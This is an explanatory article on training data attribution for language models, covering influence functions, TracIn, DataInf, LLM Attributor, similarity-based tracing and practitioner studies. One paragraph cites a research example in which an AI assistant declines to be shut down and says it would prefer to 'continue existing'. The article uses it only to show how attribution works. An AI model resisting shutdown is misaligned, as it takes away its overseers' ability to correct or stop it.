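# Visual tools for tracing a language model's output to its training documents, and their use in notebooks

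## What training data attribution is and what these tools display

A developer fine-tunes a language model on online articles about recent disasters. The model then generates the claim that directed-energy weapons caused the 2023 Hawaii wildfires, and the developer wants to know which training document led to it.

Training data attribution methods address such questions by estimating how much individual training documents contributed to a model's output. They give each document an attribution score for a particular piece of text. Visual tools then list the documents with the highest and lowest scores so that a person can open and read them. *LLM Attributor* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the wildfire case as a scenario for the Python library of the same name. The document with the highest score for the words "directed-energy weapons" was a post on X that spread the conspiracy theory.

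### Basic terms

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the tutorial for Captum, a library for explaining model outputs, the word "Palm" becomes two tokens, "_Pal" and "m". During training the model predicts each token from the ones before it. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines loss as the difference between the prediction and the correct value, which for a language model is the token that comes next. A low loss on a text therefore means the model gives that text a high probability.

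Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its predictions. The gradient for a text is the direction and size of the parameter change that would most increase the loss on that text, so a training step moves the parameters the opposite way. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains that many attribution methods compare the output's gradient with that of each training document. When the two point the same way, a training step on the document would also make the output more likely.

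Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training and uses a huge, general collection of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller collection chosen for some purpose, such as the disaster articles. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. Developers do much of this work in computational notebooks such as Jupyter or Google Colab, where they run code in cells and see the results beneath each one.

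### The question behind the score

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) framed attribution as a counterfactual question about what a model would have written if a document had been absent from the training set and everything else had stayed the same. That definition is still used. In the wildfire example, the question is what the model would have written about the fires without the post on X. The direct way to find out is to delete the post, train again and compare the two models. Doing this for each of ten thousand documents would take ten thousand training runs, so almost everyone estimates the answer.

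An influence function is one way to estimate a training document's effect on a model's output. It estimates how the trained parameters would shift if the document counted very slightly more in training, and then how that shift would change the loss on the query text, which is the text (or selected tokens in it) being examined. Deleting the document amounts to a small reduction in its weight, so the same calculation covers deletion. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) frames the question as how the model would change if the training set contained one more copy of the document.

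A positive score means the method estimates that training on the document makes the query text more likely, and a negative score means it estimates that training on the document makes the text less likely. Documents with large positive scores are called positively attributed, and those with large negative scores are called negatively attributed. A document can have a negative score even if it looks as if it should help. In Koh and Liang's experiments with handwritten digits, one training image of a 7 made the model less confident that a test image was a 7, because the two images had little in common in the model's features.

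The developer would also like to know what the model would have written instead, but the usual score only measures a change in the loss on the text that the model did write. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) illustrate the gap with a model that gives the diameter of the Moon as "3,475 kilometers". If removing a document led the model to answer "3,475,000 meters", the loss on the original wording could change a good deal even though the meaning stayed the same. If the answer became "At least 3,000 kilometers", the model would have lost information. Worledge and colleagues proposed scoring documents by changes in content, like the second one, but left that as future work. The methods that existed then worked on the loss.

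Creative Commons' *Attribution & AI Outputs* (2026) notes that the same information may appear in many places in the training data, which makes it hard to tell which copy influenced an output. If a hundred articles state a fact, deleting any one of them may change nothing, so a strict counterfactual test can give each article an effect near zero even though the model learned the fact from all of them together. For pretrained models, Anthropic found that a small fraction of the data accounts for most of the influence on a typical response, but that any single training sequence contributes much less than the information in a typical sentence. In a small fine-tuning set, one post may be the only source for a claim, which is why the wildfire case is so clear.

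There is no single "model trained without the document" to compare against, because training starts from random parameters and takes the data in random order, so two runs on identical data can produce different models. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore treat the outcome of training without the document as a distribution over possible training runs. In a small regression task, they found a data point whose removal changed the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary far more from run to run. A score that measures only the change in the average would rank that point low.

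### Contributing and corroborating

In research on language models, "attribution" has a second meaning, close to "citation". Worledge and colleagues call the two meanings contributive and corroborative attribution. Contributive attribution identifies training documents that caused an output, judged by comparison with a model trained without them. Corroborative attribution identifies documents that support what the output says. These documents can come from any source, and they support the same sentence regardless of which model wrote it.

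A NASA fact sheet that gives the Moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometers corroborates the model's answer even if the model never trained on it. The opposite case turns up in Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. Their query text was a reply in which an AI assistant declines to be shut down and says that it would prefer to "continue existing". For a model of 810 million parameters, one of the most influential training sequences was an article on Israeli coalition politics, which remarked that a government without a majority had no right to continue existing. By the method's estimate the article contributed to the reply, and it supports nothing in it. (For a model of 52 billion parameters, the top sequence was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay.)

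The post on X is estimated to have contributed to the model's answer, and it also corroborates the answer because it makes the same claim. Corroboration here means agreement between two texts, so a false document can corroborate a false answer. Documents that both contribute and corroborate are useful for debugging because, as Worledge and colleagues point out, someone looking for the origin of misinformation needs to know which of the influential documents contain it.

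People using these tools can easily confuse the two meanings. In a second scenario from Lee and colleagues, a college technologist wants to check a model's definition of an initial public offering before putting it into a finance course. He looks up the training documents behind the definition, finds one that quotes a similar definition from Wikipedia, and decides that the model's text is credible. The attribution score only helped him find the document. His confidence in the definition rests on Wikipedia, and he could have checked it in any good reference work instead.

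Verbatim matches, stretches of output that appear word for word in a training document, fall between the two. Worledge and colleagues class an exact match as corroborative, and they suggest requiring both an exact match and high influence before calling an output memorized. A match is still only corroborative when the document comes from the training data, as in OLMoTrace, a tool that searches a model's whole training corpus, because the match does not show that the document affected the output. Similarity without an exact match is even weaker evidence. *DataDignity* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for finding the source of a model's answers, warns that a document very similar to an answer did not necessarily supply the crucial fact.

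### Prompt highlighting and retrieved citations

Several well-known tools compute "attributions" without looking at training data. Captum scores parts of the prompt. In its tutorial, a model completes a prompt about the personal interests of Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida. Replacing Palm Coast with Seattle shows that the original city makes "playing golf" more likely and "hiking" less likely. Captum's scores don't show which training documents the link between Florida and golf came from. Inseq and LIT (the Language Interpretability Tool) are similar; Lee and colleagues describe both as highlighting important segments of the prompt.

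The vocabulary can be confusing. In both Captum and LLM Attributor, the function that starts the computation is called `attribute`. Captum can even score "examples": its tutorial puts four labeled movie reviews in a prompt and measures how each affects the model's verdict on a fifth. Those reviews are part of the input and don't change the model's parameters. Prompt highlighting is also much easier to check, because anyone can change a word and rerun the model, whereas changing the training data requires a new training run.

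The numbered citations in the answers of AI search products come from retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system fetches documents when someone asks a question and gives them to the model along with the question. Creative Commons notes that a system that fetches and summarizes a news article can link to it, but a model does not go back to its training data after training, so there is no comparable link to show. The summary still draws on what the model learned in training, and the link leaves that part unattributed.

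Even when a model cites a retrieved document, the citation is weaker evidence than it seems that the model used the document. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) reports evidence that the commercial model Command R+ sometimes arrived at an answer first and then searched the retrieved documents for support. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on smaller open models with better controls. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, their baseline model named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then added four words of that answer to the end of a plot summary of a Batman television episode and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead, although the Ledger article was still available.

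The citation followed the planted words for 14.0 and 14.8 percent of claims on two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9.1 percent on a third, and 2.9 percent on a set drawn from the web. These rates measure how easily a planted phrase can attract a citation, which probably differs from the share of misleading citations in ordinary use. But they show that a retrieved source, too, can corroborate an answer without contributing to it.

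### From statistics to notebooks

Influence functions predate neural language models by decades. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) traces them to Frank Hampel's 1974 work in robust statistics, the study of estimates that a few unusual observations cannot easily distort. Koh and Liang brought them to modern machine learning in 2017, crediting the statisticians Dennis Cook and Sanford Weisberg, who had used them on regression models around 1980. Koh and Liang tested the estimates on a simple handwritten-digit classifier, using one test image it had misclassified. They removed the 500 most influential training images one at a time, retraining after each removal, and found that the predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual ones.

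That classifier satisfied the theory's assumptions, in particular that training has a single best solution and reaches it. Large neural networks do not satisfy them, and the calculation also required too much computation for large models. Before 2023, the largest model it had been applied to had about 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues found approximations that need less computation and applied them to a model with 52 billion. Earlier research had found that influence functions for neural networks poorly match the effect of removing a document and retraining. Grosse and colleagues instead interpreted them as describing how the finished model would respond to small changes close to its present state.

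Computing power is now a smaller obstacle than accuracy. Liu and colleagues used four graphics processors to run several attribution methods on models of 110 billion parameters. But Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tried, partly because changing a model's parameters does not always change its behavior. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared methods on three kinds of task in *DATE-LM* and found that none was best at all three. As recently as June 2026, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues wrote in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* that determining which training data most influenced an output is "a fundamental open problem".

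Nearly all of this effort went into computing the scores. Lee and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there had been "little research on how to present the attribution results to people". The visual tools they found for text-generating models highlighted the prompt or, in Ecco's case, showed activity inside the network. They built LLM Attributor to display training documents instead, in the notebooks where developers already fine-tune and test their models.

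## Which questions practitioners ask and which tool fits each

Most research on training data attribution estimates how a model would change if a single document were missing from its training set. The few studies of possible users suggest that they want to know more than this. Some of their questions need a different kind of tool, and some have little to do with training data.

### What developers and end users wanted

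For *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (2023), Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues interviewed six developers and four end users of machine learning systems. Most worked in fields such as health care and human resources, where the EU's AI Act treats many systems as high-risk. Each interview lasted 30 to 60 minutes and covered the person's work, the role of training data in it, and the idea of training data attribution, which none of the ten knew about beforehand.

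The developers spent most of their time on data. They generally used standard model designs and improved results by collecting, checking and correcting examples, so they liked the idea of a tool that would find mislabeled or unusual ones. One doubted that a single example from a large dataset would explain much and wanted information about whole collections. Those who used explanation tools relied mostly on ready-made ones, which suggests that few would build an attribution system themselves.

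The end users had trouble knowing how far to trust a model. One used a chatbot to learn about unfamiliar subjects, so they could not judge its replies. The chatbot users were interested in training examples that would add information or help them ask better questions. A doctor wanted to see cases similar to the current one, but called looking into training data a "luxury" because it takes time.

Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024), in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, reanalyzed the same ten interviews and surveyed 31 developers. Participants imagined working on a bird identification app and a credit scoring app, and saw a model's mistake in each. They then used a mock-up of a debugging tool to choose the information about training data that would best help them understand each mistake. They could ask what would happen if they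 removed some examples, changed their labels, or gave them ten times the weight. They also chose how to measure the effect (by the loss or by one of two probabilities) and how many examples to see, from one to ten.

No participant chose the usual research setup, which removes one example and measures the change in loss. In 64 percent of the answers, participants asked for ten examples, the most the tool allowed, and nobody asked for fewer than three. Participants chose to give the examples extra weight in 39 percent of answers, remove them in 38 percent and relabel them in 23 percent. Loss was the most popular measure at 48 percent, but the preference was not statistically significant. In their written comments, participants linked their choices to what they thought had gone wrong. For example, those who suspected that the training images lacked variety tended to want more images.

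For influence functions, removing a document and giving it extra weight differ only in sign, so the distinction matters little. A developer who thinks something is missing from the data has a harder problem, because attribution scores rank only the documents already there and can't directly show what to add.

This evidence is early: the researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and social media, and the survey covered images and tables, not generated text. Some participants also tried every setting and submitted the one that improved the model most, so their answers may reflect those particular results more than the information they would normally want. The preference for groups of examples is the most convincing finding because it was strong in both scenarios and also came up in the interviews.

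Two studies from 2026 looked at whether showing sources changes people's trust, but both used sources from outside the training data. *Trust Me on This* tested answers from retrieval-augmented generation and found that showing sources had the strongest positive effect on trust, though only for factual or technical questions. People largely ignored the sources when the question was subjective. *PaperTrail* introduced an interface that links the claims in an answer to evidence in scholarly papers. Its 26 participants trusted the model less than they did with a baseline interface, but the study found no significant change in how much they relied on it.

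Both results can be right, because a source can support an answer or expose a mistake in it. An increase in trust is therefore weak evidence that a display works. A better measure would be whether people catch more false claims when they can see the training documents, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### Five questions about a model's output

For a language model, these needs lead to at least five questions, each of which requires different evidence:

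- Which document taught the model this claim? This requires an estimate of each document's effect on the output, such as a gradient score. A retraining test can then check the few documents at the top of the list.
- Why did the model use this wording and not another? A document can make both wordings more likely, so a high score for one of them isn't enough. The developer needs scores for both, to see which documents favor one over the other.
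- Did the model copy this phrase? The first thing to look for is a verbatim match in the training data. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026), which deals with diffusion models (the kind behind many image generators), warns that attribution scores alone do not establish copying.
- Which part of the corpus supports this ability? An ability such as arithmetic shows up in many outputs and probably draws on many documents. The evidence has to combine effects across groups of both.
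- Is this claim true? This requires a reliable source, which need not have been in the training data at all.

The end users' difficulty with trust mostly concerns the last question. The developers' problems fit the other four better, which is consistent with what Nguyen and colleagues concluded in 2024, that developers are the main audience for attribution.

### Four kinds of tool

LLM Attributor shows gradient scores for fine-tuning documents, and TrackStar extends such scores to pretraining data. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a search for verbatim matches across 4.6 trillion tokens. Other tools look for documents with similar meanings by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. Capabilibara maps influence across regions of a corpus, such as all the documents on one topic.

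| Kind of tool | Access needed | Waiting time | Unit displayed | What a result means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient scores | Weights, gradients and the training documents | Long at first, because every document needs a gradient; shorter later if the tool stores them | Training documents with positive or negative scores | Training on this document probably made the query text more likely, or less likely |
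| Verbatim matches | Full training data in a searchable index; no weights or gradients | Seconds, once the index exists | A stretch of the output and the passage around its match | The same words appear in the training data |
| Embedding similarity | Training data in an index; some tools also need the model's internal states, but none need gradients | Short, once the index exists | Documents or passages close to the query | This text resembles the query |
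| Maps of corpus regions | Usually weights, gradients and a corpus sorted into groups | Long computation beforehand, then quick browsing | Groups of documents | This kind of text probably helps, or hurts, the ability |

What practitioners can access often determines which tool they use. A developer who has just fine-tuned a model on a few thousand documents has everything in the second column and can start with gradient scores. For a model trained on trillions of tokens, a search index is much more practical, even if the developer would prefer an estimate of influence.

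The result can also be too narrow for the question. If a model is bad at medical questions in general because it was trained on too little medical text, a ranked list for one wrong answer may lead the developer to investigate a single odd document and miss the shortage. Several participants in the 2024 survey said that one mistake might reflect a broader problem and that grouping similar mistakes first would help.

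### Similar documents and influential documents

Similarity search is attractive because it is fast even on a huge corpus and usually returns documents that look relevant. Two recent systems show how it works and how much the choice of query matters.

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a web application that explains the behavior of OLMo 2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. Its Influence Tracing feature turns the user's prompt into an embedding and finds the nearest documents in an index of Dolma, a large open corpus, which the user can then read as possible sources of the model's response.

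ELIA's search starts from the prompt, so the results don't depend on what the model wrote. If someone types "The capital of France is", ELIA retrieves the same documents whether the model answers "Paris" or "Lyon". The documents may help a user see what the corpus contains on a subject, but they don't show why the model gave its answer.

The choice of corpus adds another uncertainty. Eidt and Feldhus describe Dolma as the training corpus for OLMo, but *OLMoTrace* lists the pretraining data of a larger OLMo 2 model as olmo-mix-1124. Although the two collections may share many documents, anyone using ELIA to look for a source should check that the document was in the training data of the model version that produced the answer.

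Eidt and Feldhus tested ELIA with 18 computer science students but did not report separate results for the document panel. The students rated the page with this panel significantly lower than the application's other two pages, apparently mainly because they found the page's heatmap of prompt words confusing.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) starts from the output instead. Its model, Steerling-8B, comes with an index of about 11 billion passages from its pretraining data. Passages of web text are usually around 150 tokens long, and a separate embedding model represents each passage as a list of 1,024 numbers. Even after heavy compression, the index is 808 gigabytes, so it stays on disk and each search reads only a small part of it.

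To trace an output, the system divides it into passages, runs each one through Steerling, and averages the model's internal states over the passage into one list of numbers. The lists in the index come from a different model, so a small trained network converts the new list into the index's format. The system then returns the indexed passages with the highest cosine similarity, a measure that is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

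Madsen and colleagues tested the index with 1,000 of its own passages, and the search returned the original passage among its top ten results 96.8 percent of the time. This shows the compression does little damage to the search. The test doesn't cover the conversion from Steerling's internal states, and it can't show whether a retrieved passage affected an output. Madsen and colleagues say they do not estimate the effect of removing a training example because the calculation would be too large at this scale. They call their method "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account".

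A similar document need not be an influential one. Suppose the disaster articles in the wildfire example had included a fact-check that rejected the claim about directed-energy weapons. It would share its subject and much of its vocabulary with the model's false answer, so a similarity search would probably rank it near the top. Training on it might nevertheless have made the false answer less likely. (It could also have made it more likely, by repeating the phrase, and similarity can't tell these cases apart.)

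A document may also have had little effect on the model because the model could already predict its text well when training reached it. In that case, the gradient was small and the parameters barely changed. This is more likely when the corpus contains many similar articles.

Conversely, a search for texts with similar meanings could easily have missed the article on Israeli coalition politics in the example from Grosse and colleagues, because the article shared a phrase with the AI assistant's reply but not a subject.

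Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, measured how often such disagreements arise by comparing 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models and five tasks. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from a separate model, or word overlap. Methods that used the same kind of information agreed moderately on how to rank the training documents, while those that used different kinds agreed little. The amount of agreement also depended on the task.

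Schoenegger and Roth suggest that methods with quite different overall rankings may still agree on which of two documents matters more, which could explain why methods that need little compute sometimes do well in practice. Their study compares methods with one another, so low agreement doesn't show which method is right. But it does mean a developer can't replace gradient scores with embedding similarity and expect the same list of documents.

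Similarity search is still useful as a first filter. Researchers have used word matching and nearest-neighbor searches to pick out candidate documents before computing scores that take more computation. However, the filter can discard an influential document that looks unrelated, and later steps won't recover it.

### Without the weights or the training data

Gradient methods need a model's parameters, which companies often keep private. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether an outsider could train a proxy model on the same data and use it to compute the scores. They tried this with image, music and text models.

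To check the scores, they retrained the target model on 50 random subsets of its training data. For each test example, they added up the scores of the documents in each subset and computed the rank correlation between these totals and the retrained models' outputs. A correlation of 1 would mean that the totals put the subsets in the same order as the outputs did, and 0 would mean that the totals did not help predict that order.

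With GPT-2 as the target, a proxy of the same design and size reached a correlation of 0.169. DistilGPT2, which is about two-thirds the size, reached 0.165, and a related model with 3 percent of the parameters reached 0.104. Using a smaller proxy reduced the correlation fairly little, but even the proxy that matched GPT-2's design and size gave weak predictions.

The proxy model's similarity in design to the target mattered more than its size. When the target was an image model called ResNet-9, a version with a quarter of the parameters scored 0.284, against 0.324 for an exact match. ResNet-18, which has more than twice the target's parameters but a less similar structure, scored only 0.099. Training the proxies to imitate the target's outputs made little difference. An outsider who can only send prompts to a model, and doesn't know how it is built, would therefore have difficulty attributing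 its outputs.

The most practical result is that scores from the original GPT-2, before any fine-tuning on the dataset, did slightly better than scores from the fine-tuned model (0.182 against 0.161). A developer could therefore use the original model's scores to screen a dataset before paying for a training run. It is less clear whether this holds for much larger models.

A proxy may also fail to explain one particular answer. Zhang and colleagues point out that their test measures whether scores fit models trained in a certain way, not whether the scores explain a specific trained copy, which may be the only one that gave the answer.

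All these experiments assumed full access to the training data. Without it, practitioners have no training documents to rank. Someone who has the weights can still compute a gradient score for a document of their own, but the score only estimates how training on that document would affect the output. It can be high even if the developers never used the document. Testing whether a text was in the training data is a separate problem called membership inference.

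The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training data. A summary may show that a provider used a certain kind of source, but it can't link a sentence in a model's output to a training document. For a closed model with undisclosed data, an outsider can search public corpora for a suspicious phrase. A match shows that the phrase was available, but not that the model trained on it. The outsider can also check whether the model's claim is true.

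Developers who control the training can instead train a model to report the sources of its own outputs, as *DebugLM* (2026) proposes. The paper argues that the usual methods are approximate, require a lot of computation, and give unstable results when a model goes through several stages of training on different data. Its method doesn't help with a model already trained in the ordinary way.

A company that hosts models can also run the attribution for its customers. Seekr's documentation page *Training data attribution* describes a feature of its fine-tuning platform, SeekrFlow, that links a response to question-and-answer pairs from the fine-tuning data. The feature works for deployed models fine-tuned on the platform after September 22, 2025. It is close to the ready-made tool that the developers in the 2023 interviews seemed to need.

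SeekrFlow labels each example's influence as high, medium or low and leaves out examples it classes as irrelevant. Labels are easier to read than raw scores, which have no familiar unit. Raw scores can also make a document with a score of 0.42 seem clearly more important than one with 0.41. One participant in the 2024 survey complained that even the loss was "not very intuitive".

But labels omit information that a developer may need. Two examples marked "high" could have nearly equal scores, or one score could be ten times the other. A scale from low to high also has no obvious place for negatively attributed documents. Seekr defines the levels in words and gives no cutoffs. For example, "high" means that an example "strongly shaped" the response. That is a causal claim, and a developer should ask for the underlying scores or run a retraining test before deleting data because of it.

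## How the attribution scores are computed

The raw scores behind a label such as "high" usually come from a dot product between two gradients, computed by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) lists five well-known methods that use a normalized version of this product. The methods differ in how they process the gradients and which saved copies of the model they use, and these choices can change which document ranks first.

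### Giving one document slightly more weight

Suppose a developer trains a model on n documents until its parameters minimize the average loss. The gradients of the documents then cancel out, because otherwise a small change to the parameters would lower the average further. This balance is the starting point for the influence function. Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DataInf*, give the formal version of the derivation:

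1. Give one document a small extra weight, ε. If g is the document's gradient, the combined gradient is now εg instead of zero.
2. Find the change in the parameters, Δ, that restores the balance. This depends on the curvature matrix H (also known as the Hessian), which describes how fast the gradient of the average loss changes as the parameters move in each direction. Moving the parameters by Δ changes that gradient by HΔ. The balance returns when HΔ + εg = 0, so Δ = −εH⁻¹g.
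3. Work out what this does to the query text. If v is the gradient of the query text's loss, the loss changes by v′Δ, the dot product of v and Δ. Substituting for Δ gives −εv′H⁻¹g.

Dropping the minus sign and the weight ε leaves a score that is positive when the document makes the query text more likely:

score = v′H⁻¹g

To attribute only a few words of the output, the developer computes v from the loss on those tokens alone.

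The matrix H⁻¹ accounts for the curvature of the average loss, which determines how far a gradient of a given size moves the parameters. In directions where the loss curves steeply, a small shift is enough to bring the total gradient back to zero, so the document has little effect. The parameters move much further in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

Deleting the document means setting ε to −1/n, so the formula predicts that the query text's loss will rise by the score divided by n. With 2,000 documents and a score of 100, the loss would rise by 0.05, so the query text would be about 5 percent less probable.

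The sign of a score is easy to misread because conventions differ. Kwon and colleagues define influence as the change in loss, so a negative score in their formulas marks a helpful document. LLM Attributor uses the opposite sign. A developer who isn't sure which convention a tool follows can score a training document against itself. In that case v equals g, and the score should mark the document as helpful, because training on a text should make that text more likely. If the score is negative, the tool uses Kwon and colleagues' convention.

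### TracIn

TracIn, which Pruthi, Liu and colleagues proposed in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020), avoids the curvature matrix by tracking how the query text's loss changes each time training uses a document. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, derives the score from a single step of gradient descent. A step on the document changes the parameters by −ηg, where η is the learning rate. This changes the query text's loss by roughly −ηv′g, so a positive dot product means that the step made the text more likely.

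Computing these products at every training step would take too long, so the practical version uses saved checkpoints:

score = sum over checkpoints of ηv′g

Both gradients come from the same checkpoint. The version in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) also divides the sum by the number of documents in each training batch, which doesn't affect the ranking. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) explains that the shortcut assumes the model is trained on every document once between consecutive checkpoints.

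Using a few checkpoints can make the estimate less accurate, because the gradients may have been quite different when training reached the document. But tracking every step will almost certainly give two copies of the same document different scores, because training reaches them at different times. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that the checkpoint version gives both copies the same score, which makes it a better estimate of a document's expected influence. A developer deciding which documents to keep will probably find the expected influence more useful than the exact history of one run.

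TracIn counts only the immediate effect of each training step, not how a step on one document changes the starting point for every later step. The formula also assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, which rescales the update for each parameter. Liu and colleagues describe newer methods that score the rescaled update instead of the raw gradient.

Many practitioners use only the last checkpoint, a method called GradDot. A few unusual documents can then dominate the results because their gradients are very large. A long document can also have a large gradient if the tool sums the loss over its tokens instead of averaging it. GradCos reduces this problem by dividing the dot product by the magnitudes of the two gradients, so only their directions affect the score.

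### DataInf

LLM Attributor uses DataInf, which simplifies the curvature matrix H because the full matrix is far too large to compute, even with LoRA. When Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B-chat with LoRA, the model had about 6.55 million trainable parameters. The full H has a row and a column for each of them, so it would contain about 43 trillion numbers and take up 172 terabytes at 4 bytes per number.

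Kwon and colleagues start with three standard simplifications, including treating each layer of the model separately and replacing H with the average of gg′ over the training documents. Here gg′ is the table of all products between pairs of entries in a document's gradient, g. This replacement needs only ordinary gradients, but the mathematical identity behind it holds for text sampled from the model's own predictions, which the training documents only approximate.

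The third simplification is damping, which adds a small positive number, λ, to the diagonal of the matrix. Without damping, the matrix has no inverse when a layer has more parameters than there are documents. Damping adds some curvature in directions where no document has a gradient.

The matrix still takes a lot of computation to invert, so DataInf makes its own approximation. It inverts each document's matrix, gg′ + λI, and then averages the inverses, whereas the correct calculation averages the matrices first and then inverts the result. Here I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The order changes the result even for ordinary numbers. The average of 1 and 9 is 5, whose inverse is 0.2, but the average of their inverses, 1 and 1/9, is about 0.56.

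The advantage is that the inverse for a single document has a simple formula. With the sign changed so that positive scores mark helpful documents, the DataInf score for one layer is

score = (1/λ) × [v′g − average over documents i of (v′gᵢ)(gᵢ′g) / (λ + gᵢ′gᵢ)]

For each layer, the formula starts with the plain gradient product, v′g, and subtracts a correction for training documents whose gradients overlap with both g and v. The tool then adds up the results for all layers. The formula contains only dot products, so the computer never has to build or invert a large matrix. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of parameters in a layer, whereas the time for exact inversion grows with the cube of that number.

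### An example where the ranking changes

A model with two parameters and two training documents shows how much the approximation can matter. The documents have gradients g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (0, 3), the query text has gradient v = (1, 1), and the damping is 1. (At a true minimum the two gradients would cancel out. These don't, which keeps the arithmetic short without affecting the comparison.)

The exact score uses the average of the two documents' matrices, which has 0.5 and 4.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Damping raises these diagonal values to 1.5 and 5.5. Document 1 therefore scores 1/1.5 = 0.67, and document 2 scores 3/5.5 = 0.55.

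DataInf inverts before averaging. In the first direction, the inverses are 1/2 for document 1 and 1 for document 2, which average 0.75. In the second direction, they are 1 and 1/10, which average 0.55. Multiplying by the gradients gives 0.75 for document 1 and 3 × 0.55 = 1.65 for document 2.

| Method | Document 1 | Document 2 | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact formula with damping | 0.67 | 0.55 | Document 1 |
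| DataInf | 0.75 | 1.65 | Document 2 |
| Plain gradient product (GradDot) | 1 | 3 | Document 2 |
| Cosine similarity (GradCos) | 0.71 | 0.71 | Tie |

Document 2 has the larger gradient, but the loss also curves much more steeply in its direction. The exact formula accounts for this and ranks document 1 higher. DataInf averages the inverse curvature of each document. Document 1 has no gradient in document 2's direction, so its inverse there is large and raises the average, which hides most of the curvature that document 2 contributes.

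The exact ranking depends on the damping. The two documents tie at a damping of 1.5, and above that the exact formula ranks document 2 first, as DataInf does. The damping rule that Kwon and colleagues use in their experiments gives 0.25 for this example. At that value the disagreement is even larger. The exact scores are 1.33 for document 1 and 0.63 for document 2, while the DataInf scores are 2.40 and 6.16.

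The two-document example shows that a reversal can happen, but not how often. To measure the typical error, Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a 355-million-parameter model, on four text classification datasets in which they had deliberately mislabeled 20 percent of the training examples. They then compared the approximate scores with exact ones. In one case with the smallest LoRA matrices, DataInf's scores had a correlation of 0.64 with the exact scores, compared with 0.50 for plain gradient products and 0.45 for LiSSA, an older method that approximates the inverse through repeated updates.

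DataInf generally became less accurate as the LoRA matrices grew. This fits the limit Kwon and colleagues derive for its error, which grows with the square of the number of parameters in a layer. That limit is also why they recommend the method for LoRA in particular. Still, at a correlation of 0.64, documents near the top of a list can easily change places.

To score 4,500 training examples on one of the datasets, DataInf took 13 seconds, LiSSA took 70 seconds, and the exact formula took 11,279 seconds, or a little over three hours.

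Kwon and colleagues also tested DataInf on text generation with Llama-2-13B-chat. They built datasets with ten types of task and 90 training examples of each type, then counted how many of the 90 highest-ranked examples for a test question matched its type. For arithmetic word problems, 99.9 percent of DataInf's highest-ranked examples matched, compared with 25.8 percent for plain gradient products. For simple changes to a sentence, such as removing all the vowels, the figures were 99.7 and 98.5 percent.

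The arithmetic result is good evidence that the correction term helps. However, every example of a given type followed the same template, and finding examples of the right type is easier than identifying which document taught the model a particular claim. Agreement with the exact formula also does not show that the formula predicts the effect of retraining.

### LLM Attributor's checkpoints and median

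Lee and colleagues found that DataInf worked well when test prompts closely resembled the training data, but less well on general tasks with free-form prompts. They attribute the weaker results to the order of the training data, which can strongly affect the gradients. The method may treat a document used near the end of training differently from one used much earlier.

To use LLM Attributor, the developer reshuffles the training documents every few iterations, for example at the start of each epoch (one full pass through the data), and saves a checkpoint at each shuffle. LLM Attributor then computes a DataInf score for every document at every checkpoint and reports each document's median score. Developers therefore have to plan for attribution before fine-tuning. Someone who kept only the final model can still compute scores, but can't use the median to smooth them.

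The median reduces the effect of one unusual checkpoint. Suppose document A scores 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 at three checkpoints, while document B scores 0.3 each time. B ranks higher by median, at 0.3 against 0.2, but A ranks higher if the scores are added up, as in TracIn, at 1.2 against 0.9. If A's score of 0.9 was an accident of the training order, B should rank higher. But if the model learned the claim from A during that part of training, using the median ranks the document the developer is looking for below B.

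Taking the median across checkpoints also makes scores for groups of documents harder to calculate. At a single checkpoint, a group's score is the sum of its documents' scores, but medians don't add up. If one document scores 0, 1 and 5 at three checkpoints and another scores 5, 1 and 0, each has a median of 1, but their combined scores are 5, 2 and 5, with a median of 5. To find the effect of a whole group, a developer should add up the scores at each checkpoint before taking the median.

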